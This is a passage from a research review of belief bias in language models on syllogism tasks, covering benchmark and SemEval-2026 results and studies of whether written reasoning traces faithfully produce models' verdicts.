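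In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) studied confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports a belief and resist evidence against it. Each conversation began with a hypothesis and general rules about made-up things, such as "Kitylu". Later turns added facts that supported the hypothesis, defeated it or were irrelevant, and the model had to say each time whether the hypothesis still held. For cases in which the model had just answered "yes", the researchers subtracted its accuracy after contrary evidence from its accuracy after supporting evidence. A gap of 0 means no confirmation bias on this measure. They tested two kinds of reasoning: default reasoning, in which a general rule holds unless there is an exception, and inheritance reasoning, in which members of a category inherit its properties unless something blocks them.

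| Model | Gap, default reasoning | Gap, inheritance reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B, with thinking | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |

Thinking removed nearly all of Qwen3-32B's confirmation bias in default reasoning. It also reduced the proportion of conversations in which the model kept its first answer throughout, even though the correct answer changed, from 48% to 3%. But GPT-5-mini, also a reasoning model, had as large a gap in default reasoning as Qwen3-32B without thinking. After contrary evidence, it correctly classified the evidence as weakening the hypothesis 95% of the time, but it gave the correct new verdict only 20% of the time. So a model can correctly identify the effect of evidence without applying it to its answer.

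Because the words were made up, knowledge of the world could not influence these answers. The belief being tested was the model's own earlier verdict in the conversation, and the results show that thinking can help a model abandon it. That counts against the rationalization view in this one case, but it is indirect evidence about believability. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two reasoning configurations.

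The effect was much smaller in Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They started from about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and for each one used questions at five levels, from a neutral request for information to a demand for an article with evidence that the claim is true. A language model then judged whether each response agreed with the claim. Its judgments agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of about 400 responses (an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect). The table shows the percentage of responses that took the right position at the lowest and highest reasoning settings tested.

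| Model | True claims, low | True claims, high | False claims, low | False claims, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2 | 75.1 | 45.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.8 | 69.8 | 54.7 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.0 | 77.3 | 59.7 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 74.3 | 74.1 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.4 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.2 | 86.2 | 68.6 | 73.7 |

More reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. With reasoning, the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims and still agreed more often when the question asserted the claim more strongly.

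The two Qwen models improved on false claims but got worse on true ones. Part of their improvement may therefore come from a greater tendency to disagree, just as a greater tendency to say "yes" could explain gains on BIS Reasoning 1.0. GPT-OSS 20B and Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both kinds of claim, which a change in the tendency to agree cannot explain.

Judging whether a syllogism is valid requires a model to set aside what it knows, but answering a question with a false assumption depends on that knowledge, and writing more cannot supply a fact the model lacks. Sathyanathan and colleagues similarly suggest that models can notice and undo mistakes more easily in mathematics and logic than in factual matters. They read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 32B had supported false claims. In 57% of these, the model expressed uncertainty in its trace, and in most of those cases it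 then made small errors while collecting supporting evidence and built on them. They think reinforcement learning may contribute, because it rewards settling on a single answer. If they are right, reasoning training should help more with syllogisms than with factual claims, since a syllogism's premises supply everything the model needs.

### Whether instruction tuning increases belief bias

Before reinforcement learning for reasoning became common, developers mainly used instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of instructions and good responses. Some also added reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families before and after such training. They reused the syllogisms of Dasgupta and colleagues but added more wordings of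 the question.

They calculated two scores. For valid arguments, the score is accuracy when the conclusion is believable minus accuracy when the argument uses nonsense words. For invalid arguments, it is accuracy when the conclusion is unbelievable minus accuracy when the argument uses nonsense words. A positive score means that belief helped the model reach the right verdict. The last row of the table comes from a later study, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*.

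| Base model → tuned model | Valid, before | Valid, after | Invalid, before | Invalid, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 davinci → text-davinci-002 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3 davinci → text-davinci-003 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.65 |
| T5 → Flan-T5 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Mistral → Mistral-Instruct | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| OLMo → tuned OLMo | 0.04 | −0.32 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

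In the three families from 2023, scores were near zero before tuning and clearly positive afterwards. Training on human preferences, which text-davinci-003 had and text-davinci-002 did not, was associated with slightly higher scores.

The increase in measured bias from base to tuned models may be partly an artifact. The researchers scored the base models by the probability they gave to a fixed set of answers, but read the tuned models' answers from the text they wrote. A base model that could not do the task, and so gave nearly the same verdict to every argument, would also have a bias score of about zero. Dasgupta and colleagues found a strong bias in Chinchilla, which had no instruction tuning, and Lampinen and colleagues found that tuning had no consistent effect on bias.

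After tuning, OLMo was less accurate on valid arguments with believable conclusions than on valid nonsense arguments, but much more accurate on invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions than on invalid nonsense arguments. Belief bias would raise both scores above the scores on nonsense arguments. A model that rejected arguments about real things more often than arguments about nonsense would produce this pattern.

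The 2025 study then tested where such biases come from. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo and T5 on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared a base model had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared instruction data. The researchers concluded that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, is the main source of the biases, and that later training changes how they appear. This agrees with the conjecture of Bertolazzi and colleagues that the link between validity and truth comes from the training text. If so, reinforcement learning starts from a model that already has belief bias. However, the conclusion is about the 32 biases together, and the study did not include reinforcement learning for reasoning.

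### The missing experiment

A brief search found no study that measures belief bias in the same base model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Suitable pairs of models exist, including DeepSeek-V3 Base and R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from that base model and has released. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists pairs of smaller models, including TinyZero, which started from Qwen2.5-3B-Base, and Logic-RL, which started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B.

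The experiment would test each model with direct answers and with written reasoning, using the same balanced set of syllogisms, and calculate CE in all four conditions. Three comparisons would then separate the explanations:

- If CE is lower after training even in direct answers, the training has changed how the model judges arguments without writing.
- If CE falls equally before and after training when the models write, prompting alone provides the benefit and reinforcement learning adds little.
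- If CE falls further after training only when the models write, reinforcement learning has taught the model to write better reasoning.

Qwen2.5-7B would be a good starting point because it still showed considerable bias after step-by-step reasoning, with a CE of about 0.15 in the test by Bertolazzi and colleagues. If a version trained by reinforcement learning had the same CE when it reasoned, the training would not have reduced the bias further. A CE near 0.02, like that of the smaller Qwen-3 models, would be strong evidence that it had.

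Base models often ignore instructions, so the researchers would need solved examples in the prompt to get a readable verdict, and should use the same examples and scoring for the base and trained models. They would also need to match the length of the reasoning in at least one comparison. A trained model writes far more than its base model, so a benefit from longer reasoning could otherwise look like a benefit from better reasoning.

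A further version could test whether the reward leads models to judge arguments by belief instead of logic. Researchers would train two copies of one base model on syllogisms, rewarding only correct verdicts. One copy would see only arguments where logic and belief agree, and the other would see all four combinations of validity and believability equally often. If rewarding correct verdicts is enough to teach sound reasoning, both copies should do well on arguments where logic and belief conflict. If the first copy does much worse, the choice of training questions matters as much as the training method.

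## Longer arguments, other languages and newer models

The near-zero scores for belief bias come mostly from short, plainly worded English syllogisms. The remainder view predicts that the bias will return on harder problems. A 2026 competition used varied wording, irrelevant premises and eleven languages besides English. Several teams also ran ordinary language models on the task as baselines, and those results are the most direct evidence available on this prediction.

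### SemEval-2026 Task 11

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams build language-processing systems for a common task. Task 11 of 2026 asked for systems that judge whether a syllogism is valid, however plausible it is. It had four parts:

1. Judge syllogisms in English.
2. Judge English syllogisms with irrelevant premises mixed in, and pick out the premises that the conclusion depends on.
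3. Judge syllogisms in twelve languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch, Portuguese, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Telugu.
4. Do the second task in all twelve languages.

The training data were in English only. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) lists 80 pilot syllogisms, 960 for training and 191 for the English test. The wording varies more than in earlier tests. In one training item, the premises are "Not all canines are aquatic creatures known as fish" and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion, that every canine is a mammal, is true but does not follow.

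The extra premises in the second and fourth parts make the text longer, but a valid conclusion still follows from just two premises. These parts therefore test whether a model gets distracted, rather than the remainder view's prediction that bias builds up over a long chain of inference.

### The competition's content effect

The organizers' "total content effect" (total CE) is broader than CE. It is the average of four gaps in accuracy, each counted as positive:

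- between believable and unbelievable arguments, among the valid ones
- between believable and unbelievable arguments, among the invalid ones
- between valid and invalid arguments, among the believable ones
- between valid and invalid arguments, among the unbelievable ones

The first two gaps can reveal belief bias, but the last two also grow when a model leans towards one verdict. For example, a model that always answers "invalid" has a CE of 0 and a total CE of 50 percentage points. In the test by Bertolazzi and colleagues, Gemma3-12B had a CE of about zero after step-by-step reasoning, but its total CE would be 5 to 6 points because of the invalid arguments it accepted.

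Total CE is never smaller than CE. CE is (a + b)/2, where a is the accuracy advantage of believable conclusions on valid arguments and b is the advantage of unbelievable conclusions on invalid ones. The first two gaps add up to at least a + b. So do the last two, because (A(valid, believable) − A(invalid, believable)) + (A(invalid, unbelievable) − A(valid, unbelievable)) also equals a + b. The average of all four is at least (a + b)/2, so a low total CE is good evidence that a model has little belief bias on the test, but a high one could have another cause.

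### How the score treats small effects

The organizers ranked systems in the first and third parts by a combined score:

Combined score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total CE))

Total CE is expressed in percentage points in this formula. The system in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* had an accuracy of 95.29% and a total CE of 3.21, so the formula gives 95.29 / (1 + ln 4.21), or about 39.1, close to the published score of 39.08. If total CE were expressed as a fraction (0.0321), the score would be about 92.

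Even a very small effect lowers the combined score sharply. Suppose a system gets one of the 191 English test items wrong, and that item is in a group of 47. Its accuracy on that group is then 2.13 points lower than on the other three. Two of the four gaps are 2.13 and the other two are 0, so total CE is 1.06. The combined score is 99.48 / (1 + ln 2.06), or about 57.7, which is 42 points lower than it would be without the mistake.

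*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the leaderboard, which includes two entries with exactly this result. Another entry made four mistakes and scored 95.81. Its total CE was only 0.02, which is what one mistake in each group would produce.

The UFAL-CUNI researchers calculated the total CE that an unbiased model would show by chance. For a model with accuracy a on every group and N items per group, the expected value is about 200 × √(a(1 − a)/(πN)). With 98% accuracy and 48 items per group, that is 2.3 points, enough to cut the combined score to less than half that of a perfect system. When the researchers compared simulated unbiased models with the submissions to the first part, only four submissions had a significantly larger effect, so the ranking is a poor guide to which systems are biased.

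### A small reasoning model

As a baseline, the UFAL-CUNI researchers asked Qwen3 4B Thinking, a small reasoning model, to judge the syllogisms directly. They used the first 500 training items and built harder versions of them. In one version, they added three to five irrelevant premises to each item. In another, they had Claude Opus 4.6 translate each item into a randomly chosen competition language.

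| Version | Accuracy (%) | Total CE | 95% interval for total CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.17 | 14.67 | 11.31 to 18.31 |
| English, irrelevant premises | 83.40 | 14.92 | 11.45 to 18.80 |
| Twelve languages | 83.01 | 14.88 | 11.24 to 18.81 |
| Twelve languages, irrelevant premises | 81.39 | 17.83 | 13.75 to 22.04 |

(The combined scores printed for the first and third rows are about half of what the formula gives.)

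Extra premises and translation made little difference, but total CE was already high in plain English. An unbiased model with 84% accuracy would average a total CE of about 3.7 on a test of this size. But Bertolazzi and colleagues found almost no bias in Qwen3-4B after step-by-step reasoning, though that result apparently came from incomplete replies. The competition's more varied wording may explain part of the difference.

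Wrong labels explain a few more of the errors. The UFAL-CUNI researchers reviewed the 21 mistakes their system made on the 500 items and attributed 10 to incorrect labels and 9 to ambiguities in the logic. One mislabeled item said that all animals are flightless and that all birds are animals, but the dataset marked as invalid the conclusion that all birds are flightless. Still, 19 doubtful items out of 500 cannot account for an error rate of 16%.

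It is unclear how much of the total CE of 14.67 is belief bias. A model that ignored content but got 99% of one kind of argument (valid or invalid) right and 69.5% of the other would have almost the same accuracy and total CE. At the other extreme, if the whole 14.67 came from belief, the model would have been wrong on about 8.5% of the arguments where logic and belief agree and 23% of those where they conflict. Either way, a good part of its errors had nothing to do with belief.

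The team also tested the symbolic reasoning that the near-removal view relies on. They gave Qwen3 4B Thinking the premises and conclusion as logical formulas and asked whether the conclusion was valid. Accuracy was lower than on the original text, at 79%, and total CE rose to 20. In the full system, a theorem prover given formulas from the same model got 96% right, so the formulas were mostly correct and the model reasoned poorly from them. However, the formulas still contained the category words. In standard notation, they also lack existential import, so a model that took them literally would reject the disputed forms, which the competition counts as valid.

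### Llama 4, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS

In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, researchers at Amazon Web Services tested five open models on 200 of the English training items. The table shows accuracy and total CE for three of their prompts. The first asks for a one-word answer, the second asks the model to identify the logical structure before answering, and the third gives worked examples with written reasoning.

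| Model | One word | Structure first | Worked examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.0 / 3.5 | 84.0 / 5.9 | 88.5 / 10.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.0 / 13.7 | 85.0 / 4.8 | 88.5 / 11.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.5 / 8.9 | 88.0 / 5.1 | 89.0 / 5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.0 / 15.7 | 75.5 / 19.9 | 76.0 / 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.0 / 13.7 | 65.5 / 31.1 | 73.0 / 18.9 |

The researchers concluded that written reasoning does not reduce the content effect (CE) in every model, but their evidence is weak for the first three models. With 50 items in each group, an unbiased model with 85 to 88% accuracy would average a total CE of 5 to 6, so Qwen3-32B's scores with written reasoning are no higher than chance would produce.

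The two GPT-OSS models are both reasoning models, and both did worse when the prompt asked for reasoning, but belief is probably not the main cause. A model's total CE would equal its error rate if its only mistakes were rejecting valid arguments regardless of content, and would be twice its error rate if its only mistakes came from following belief. On the second prompt, GPT-OSS-20B had an error rate of 34.5% and a total CE of 31.1, and GPT-OSS-120B had 24.5% and 19.9, so both were much closer to the first pattern. The researchers also counted any reply without a readable verdict as "invalid", so these errors may have come from long traces that ran out of space. This is a guess, but it fits Poddar and colleagues' finding that GPT-OSS-20B was nearly perfect on their syllogisms.

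Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think that the problem persists. In *Thinking in Schemas*, they had models work out the logical form of an argument before applying it to the content. They report much lower content effects than existing approaches achieve, both in large models that they only prompted and in smaller ones that they trained, so the existing approaches must have left some bias.

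### Gemini 3 Flash

Muhamad and colleagues tested a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the newest model with a result. They built a system that used the model to rewrite each syllogism in a standard form, and compared the system with the model's own judgments. The table shows the model's own judgments and the average total CE expected from an unbiased model of the same accuracy, calculated with the UFAL-CUNI formula for 48 items per group.

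| Version | Accuracy (%) | Total CE | Expected without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.43 | 2.13 | 2.0 |
| English, irrelevant premises | 95.78 | 5.00 | 3.3 |
| Twelve languages | 96.87 | 4.16 | 2.8 |
| Twelve languages, irrelevant premises | 86.98 | 7.29 | 5.5 |

In English, the effect matches that of an unbiased model. It is somewhat larger in the other versions, though chance could easily produce differences of this size. Because CE cannot exceed total CE, belief bias was at most 0.02 in English and 0.07 in the hardest version. The harder task lowered the model's accuracy far more than it can have increased its bias. Muhamad and colleagues found that irrelevant premises often distracted the model from the two that mattered.

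The errors in the multilingual test also seem to come mostly from misunderstanding the language. They were spread over six languages, and all but one were rejections of valid arguments. In one Spanish example, the model read a phrase meaning "it is not the case that every key is an object" as "no key is an object."

Muhamad and colleagues give one English error as an example of plausibility bias. The argument goes from the premises that no bikes are cars and all bikes are vehicles to the conclusion that some vehicles are bikes. Gemini classified the argument as valid, but it is marked invalid in the answer key. However, the competition assumes that categories have members, and if bikes exist, the conclusion follows from the second premise alone. The UFAL-CUNI researchers found a test item of the same form and described it as logically valid but not a proper syllogism, because it does not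 use its three categories in the required way. Gemini's answer is defensible and weak evidence of bias.

Muhamad and colleagues specify the temperature and random seed but no thinking level, so it is uncertain how much the model reasoned before it answered. They also report an earlier experiment in which Gemini judged the raw English text with 92.10% accuracy and a total CE of 10.63, more than twice what an unbiased model would average. It is unclear why the results differ.

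### Reasoning about possibility and obligation

Bertolazzi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Balappanawar and colleagues that also found belief bias across several rules of propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if".

Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested inferences about what is obligatory or permitted, and matching ones about what is certain or possible. They used 20 believable, 20 unbelievable and 20 nonsense examples of each logical pattern. The nonsense examples serve as a control that most of the syllogism tests lack. They tested five models, none of them reasoning models, with one-word answers and with step-by-step reasoning of up to 1,024 tokens.

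Content had the largest effect on the inference from "it is not possible that X" to "it is not certain that X". This inference is valid, since nothing impossible is certain. An example with unbelievable content might go from "it is not possible that fire needs oxygen" to "it is not certain that fire needs oxygen". The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and then with written reasoning.

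| Model | Believable | Unbelievable | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 → 70 | 30 → 25 | 95 → 95 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 → 55 | 20 → 15 | 65 → 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 → 55 | 65 → 15 | 100 → 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 → 100 | 20 → 30 | 80 → 100 |
| Phi-4 | 90 → 70 | 25 → 15 | 85 → 60 |

With written reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B solved all 40 believable and nonsense problems but only 6 of the 20 unbelievable ones. The model could clearly handle the logic, so belief is the most likely cause of the 14 errors. This is some of the clearest evidence that belief bias can survive written reasoning, although the numbers are small and the pattern is the worst case. On four other valid patterns about certainty and possibility, the same model's gap between believable and unbelievable content fell from 10 points to 2.5 when it reasoned, which fits the view that written reasoning nearly removes the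 bias.

Reasoning did not always help with obligation either. On the inference from "you are not permitted to do X" to "it is obligatory not to do X", GPT-4o's accuracy fell with reasoning from 45% to 0% on the unbelievable problems and from 100% to 60% on the believable ones. Ozeki and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting generally helped little or did harm on these problems, often because a mistake in an intermediate step led to the wrong verdict. It helped more on their syllogisms about obligation, where GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 78% to 86%.

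### Which recent models have results

A search found no published test of belief bias in syllogisms for any flagship model released in 2026. Newer models appear in the competition papers as tools. The UFAL-CUNI researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to translate test items, and Abi Akl and colleagues used ChatGPT 5.2 to turn syllogisms into logical formulas. The study of disputed syllogisms included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but did not compare believable with unbelievable conclusions.

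The table lists the newest model from each of six developers in the studies that the search found.

| Developer | Newest model tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash | Total CE of 2.1 in English and 7.3 in the hardest version |
| OpenAI | GPT-5-mini | 99.7% on valid Japanese syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | Total CE of 3.5 to 13.7, depending on the prompt |
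| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next 80B | A large gap for the thinking version, which a tendency to reject arguments explains |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1 | A gap of 7.9 points between congruent and incongruent arguments, with one-word answers |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 7% on the same Japanese syllogisms |

The OpenAI and Anthropic results come from Nguyen and colleagues' benchmark, so they are accuracy figures and not measures of bias.

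Running the same tests on current models might not settle much. Gemini 3 Flash made only three or four mistakes on the English test, too few to show whether belief caused them. A larger test of the same kind would be of limited help, since even with 1,000 items an unbiased model with 98% accuracy would average a total CE of 1.0 by chance. Syllogisms that need several linked inferences would produce more errors to analyze and would test the remainder view's prediction about long arguments.

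## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict or justifies it

The number of wrong verdicts shows how much belief bias remains after a model reasons in writing, but not whether the written reasoning produced the verdict or justified one the model had already reached. This matters in practice because more room to write could help a model that makes mistakes while reasoning, but not one whose verdict is already fixed.

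### Four kinds of faulty trace

The argument "No flowers are animals. All reptiles are flowers. Therefore no reptiles are animals." is valid. A model that writes out its reasoning and then calls the argument invalid could reach that verdict in at least four ways. The traces in the table are invented.

| Kind of trace | Example |
|---|---|
| **Open appeal to the facts** | "Reptiles are animals, so the conclusion is false and the argument is invalid." |
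| **Rejected derivation** | "All reptiles are flowers and no flowers are animals, so no reptiles are animals. But that is absurd, so the argument is invalid." |
| **Misstated premise** | "Some reptiles are flowers, and no flowers are animals. The other reptiles could still be animals, so the argument is invalid." |
| **Ordinary slip** | "One of the premises is negative, and nothing follows from a negative premise, so the argument is invalid." |

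If a model openly appeals to the facts in its trace, it shows belief bias but is not rationalizing, because it gives the believability of the conclusion as the reason for its verdict. Anyone who reads the trace can see that the model has applied the wrong standard.

When a model correctly derives a conclusion but then calls the argument invalid because the conclusion is unbelievable, its written reasoning is not a rationalization of the verdict. If a lean towards "invalid" had controlled the reasoning from the start, the model would probably not have written a correct proof that the argument is valid.

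The misstated premise is the main candidate for reasoning that justifies a verdict the model had already reached. The argument would be invalid if only some reptiles were flowers, so the model reasons correctly after the misstatement, and its only error is the one needed to reach the believable verdict. But a model that had not settled on a verdict could make the same error. "All reptiles are flowers" is an unlikely sentence, and the model may replace it with a more plausible one when restating it, as the remainder view would predict.

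An ordinary slip in reasoning doesn't depend on the argument's content. The false rule in the example distorts a real one, that nothing follows from two negative premises, and it would also lead a model to reject the same argument about made-up things like blargs and zimons. Such slips suggest rationalization only if they keep producing the believable verdict. A single trace can therefore give good reason to rule out rationalization, but it can't establish that rationalization occurred.

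### Cases from logic problems

*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example of a model rejecting its own correct derivation. The paper introduces a tool that restricts a model's inferences to those a theorem prover accepts, and tests it on problems whose rules often contradict common sense. In one problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to decide whether Sam, a snake, was luminous. It correctly inferred from the rules that Sam was a sheep, then wrote that this contradicted Sam's being a snake and gave up on the question.

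The theorem prover had approved the step, so the failure can't be due to invalid logic. Poesia and colleagues describe such cases as occasional and give no rate. These cases can't have been common on ordinary syllogisms, because GPT-3.5 Turbo with the tool answered almost all of Dasgupta and colleagues' syllogisms correctly, whatever their content.

Maraia and colleagues give an example that is closer to rationalization. The argument is "All cows are mammals. Some mammals are not birds. Therefore no birds are cows." It is invalid, but its conclusion is true. The model wrote that a bird cannot be a cow "because a bird is not a mammal", and called the argument valid. It had replaced the second premise with a stronger claim that happens to be true, and the conclusion does follow from that claim and the first premise.

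They give no count of such cases, and the example doesn't show whether the verdict came first. The model may have written the reasoning to support "valid", or it may have added a familiar fact about birds and then reasoned correctly from it.

A model can misstate a premise for reasons unrelated to belief. Gemini 3 Flash misread a Spanish premise about keys and objects, probably because of the grammar. GPT-4's habit of answering "contradiction" instead of "neither" is an ordinary error. The Japanese models that discussed whether a premise was true until they ran out of space were making something like an open appeal to the facts.

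### How much bias short traces left

Maraia and colleagues measured belief bias in six models with a score that they call bias-penalized accuracy:

Bias-penalized accuracy = accuracy × (1 − belief gap)

The belief gap is the absolute difference between a model's scores on congruent and incongruent items. A model with 90% accuracy and a gap of 20 points would score 72. The English test is balanced, so the gap equals the size of the content effect (CE).

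The paper reports only the combined score for step-by-step answers, not accuracy or the gap, but the score limits how large the gap can be. Accuracy on congruent arguments can't exceed 100%, so a model with a gap of g has an overall accuracy of at most 1 − g/2 and a score of at most (1 − g/2)(1 − g). Solving for g gives the largest possible gap, shown in the fourth column of the table. The last column shows the models' direct answers when letters replaced the categories.

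| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Largest possible gap, step by step (points) | Direct answer, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 81.7 | 13 | 83.2 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 72.3 | 83.1 | 12 | 88.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 51.8 | 69.9 | 22 | 83.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79.4 | 86.8 | 9 | 93.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 34.3 | 53 | 85.0 |
| Ministral-14B | 63.9 | 76.2 | 17 | 84.5 |

Reasoning raised every score, and the average rose from 58 to 72. Mistral-7B barely improved, and its gap must still have been at least 31 points unless its accuracy was below chance. Yet it scored 85 when the arguments used letters, so it could handle most of the logic. It is therefore the study's best candidate for rationalization. By contrast, Qwen-2.5-7B's step-by-step score with real categories was almost as high as its direct score with letters.

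The short traces probably explain some of the remaining errors. The prompt asked for a conclusion within a few sentences, and the researchers cut off every reply at 512 tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues also tested three of the models, and their results give the following scores on the same formula.

| Model | Maraia: direct | Maraia: step by step | Bertolazzi: direct | Bertolazzi: step by step |
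|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51 | 82 | 44 | 77 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 72 | 83 | 68 | 97 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 87 | 76 | 94 |

The direct scores are similar, but reasoning helped the two newer models much more in the experiment by Bertolazzi and colleagues. The 512-token limit may have affected Qwen-3-14B most, because it writes a long trace by default. If a reply contained no clear final answer, the scoring program looked for "valid" or "invalid" in its last 200 characters. In an unfinished trace, that word might not be a verdict. Differences between the two sets of arguments could also matter.

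According to the paper, the researchers ran step-by-step prompting on only three models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) and a third of the data, although the paper prints English results for all six models. Reasoning helped less in other languages than in English. In Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, Qwen-2.5-7B's average score was 55 with or without step-by-step prompting.

### Writing the trace and reading off the answer

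Belief could distort the trace while the model writes it, or it could distort the answer that the model draws from a finished trace. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* separates these two stages. In symbols,

P(trace, answer | question) = P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

and belief can affect either factor on the right.

The researchers tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B on multiple-choice questions about common sense, social situations, physical facts and mathematics. They treated the probabilities a model gave the options when it answered directly as its belief, and measured the strength of that belief by entropy, where lower entropy means a stronger belief. On a yes/no question, entropy ranges from 0 to 1, and a 95–5 split has an entropy of 0.29 while a 55–45 split has an entropy of 0.99. To find out which answer a trace supported, they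 had four larger models read it and took a majority vote.

When a model had a strong belief, its traces were shorter, included less about why the other options were wrong, and more often supported its original answer. Easy questions alone could explain this pattern, but when Mistral-7B was confidently wrong on common-sense questions, it usually stayed wrong after reasoning. As it became more confidently wrong, its overall accuracy fell steadily while its ability to follow its own trace changed much less, so most of the loss happened while it was writing the trace.

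The models usually gave the answer their trace supported, especially when a step stated it outright. On the common-sense questions, Mistral-7B did so for about 96% of the traces that stated the answer and about 80% of the others.

Another experiment tested the second stage directly by giving one model a trace written by another. The researchers chose questions where the trace contained enough information to settle the question and supported a different answer from the one the reading model gave directly. The table shows how often the reading model switched to the trace's answer.

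| Questions | Writer → reader | Strong belief (%) | Medium belief (%) | Weak belief (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Mistral → OLMo | 50.0 | 63.6 | 77.6 |
| Common sense | OLMo → Mistral | 51.0 | 71.8 | 83.3 |
| Social situations | Mistral → OLMo | 41.7 | 42.5 | 56.5 |
| Social situations | OLMo → Mistral | 38.0 | 56.7 | 69.8 |

A strong belief often outweighed a trace that contradicted it. This looks like GPT-3.5 Turbo's rejected derivation, but refusing to follow the trace was not always a mistake, because the trace came from another model and could support a wrong answer.

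None of the questions were syllogisms. The mathematics problems are probably the closest, since everything needed to solve them is in the question. Reasoning helped most on these, raising accuracy from 22% to 34% in Mistral-7B, from 29% to 48% in Llama3-8B and from 24% to 53% in OLMo2-7B. Reasoning made Mistral-7B slightly worse on the common-sense questions. These results are mildly encouraging for syllogisms, but a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion combines a problem like the mathematical ones with a strong belief about the answer. The researchers note that they did not test reasoning models, which can change course in the middle of a trace.

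### Rates of rationalization in paired questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often models rationalize on ordinary questions. The researchers wrote 4,834 pairs of factual yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. A model that gives the same answer to both must be wrong on one, and comparing the two reasoning traces can show how it justified the contradiction.

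For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. It could argue here that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each trace looks reasonable by itself, but the reasoning used for the first question would give "yes" to the second.

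The researchers collected ten step-by-step responses to every question from 15 models. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- Accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 points.
- The model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5% on all questions of that type (for example, all questions about which film came out later).
- The question that it got wrong more often was the one whose right answer went against that lean.

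| Model | Unfaithful pairs (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without thinking | 1.84 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 0.04 |

The lowest rate of unfaithful pairs is 2 out of 4,834. The three models that reason at length have the three lowest rates in the table. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate may be low partly because the thinking version often declined to answer. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, at least one of its ten responses had no clear answer on 27% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, this fell to 6.5%, and its rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly because it sometimes invented facts to reach an answer.

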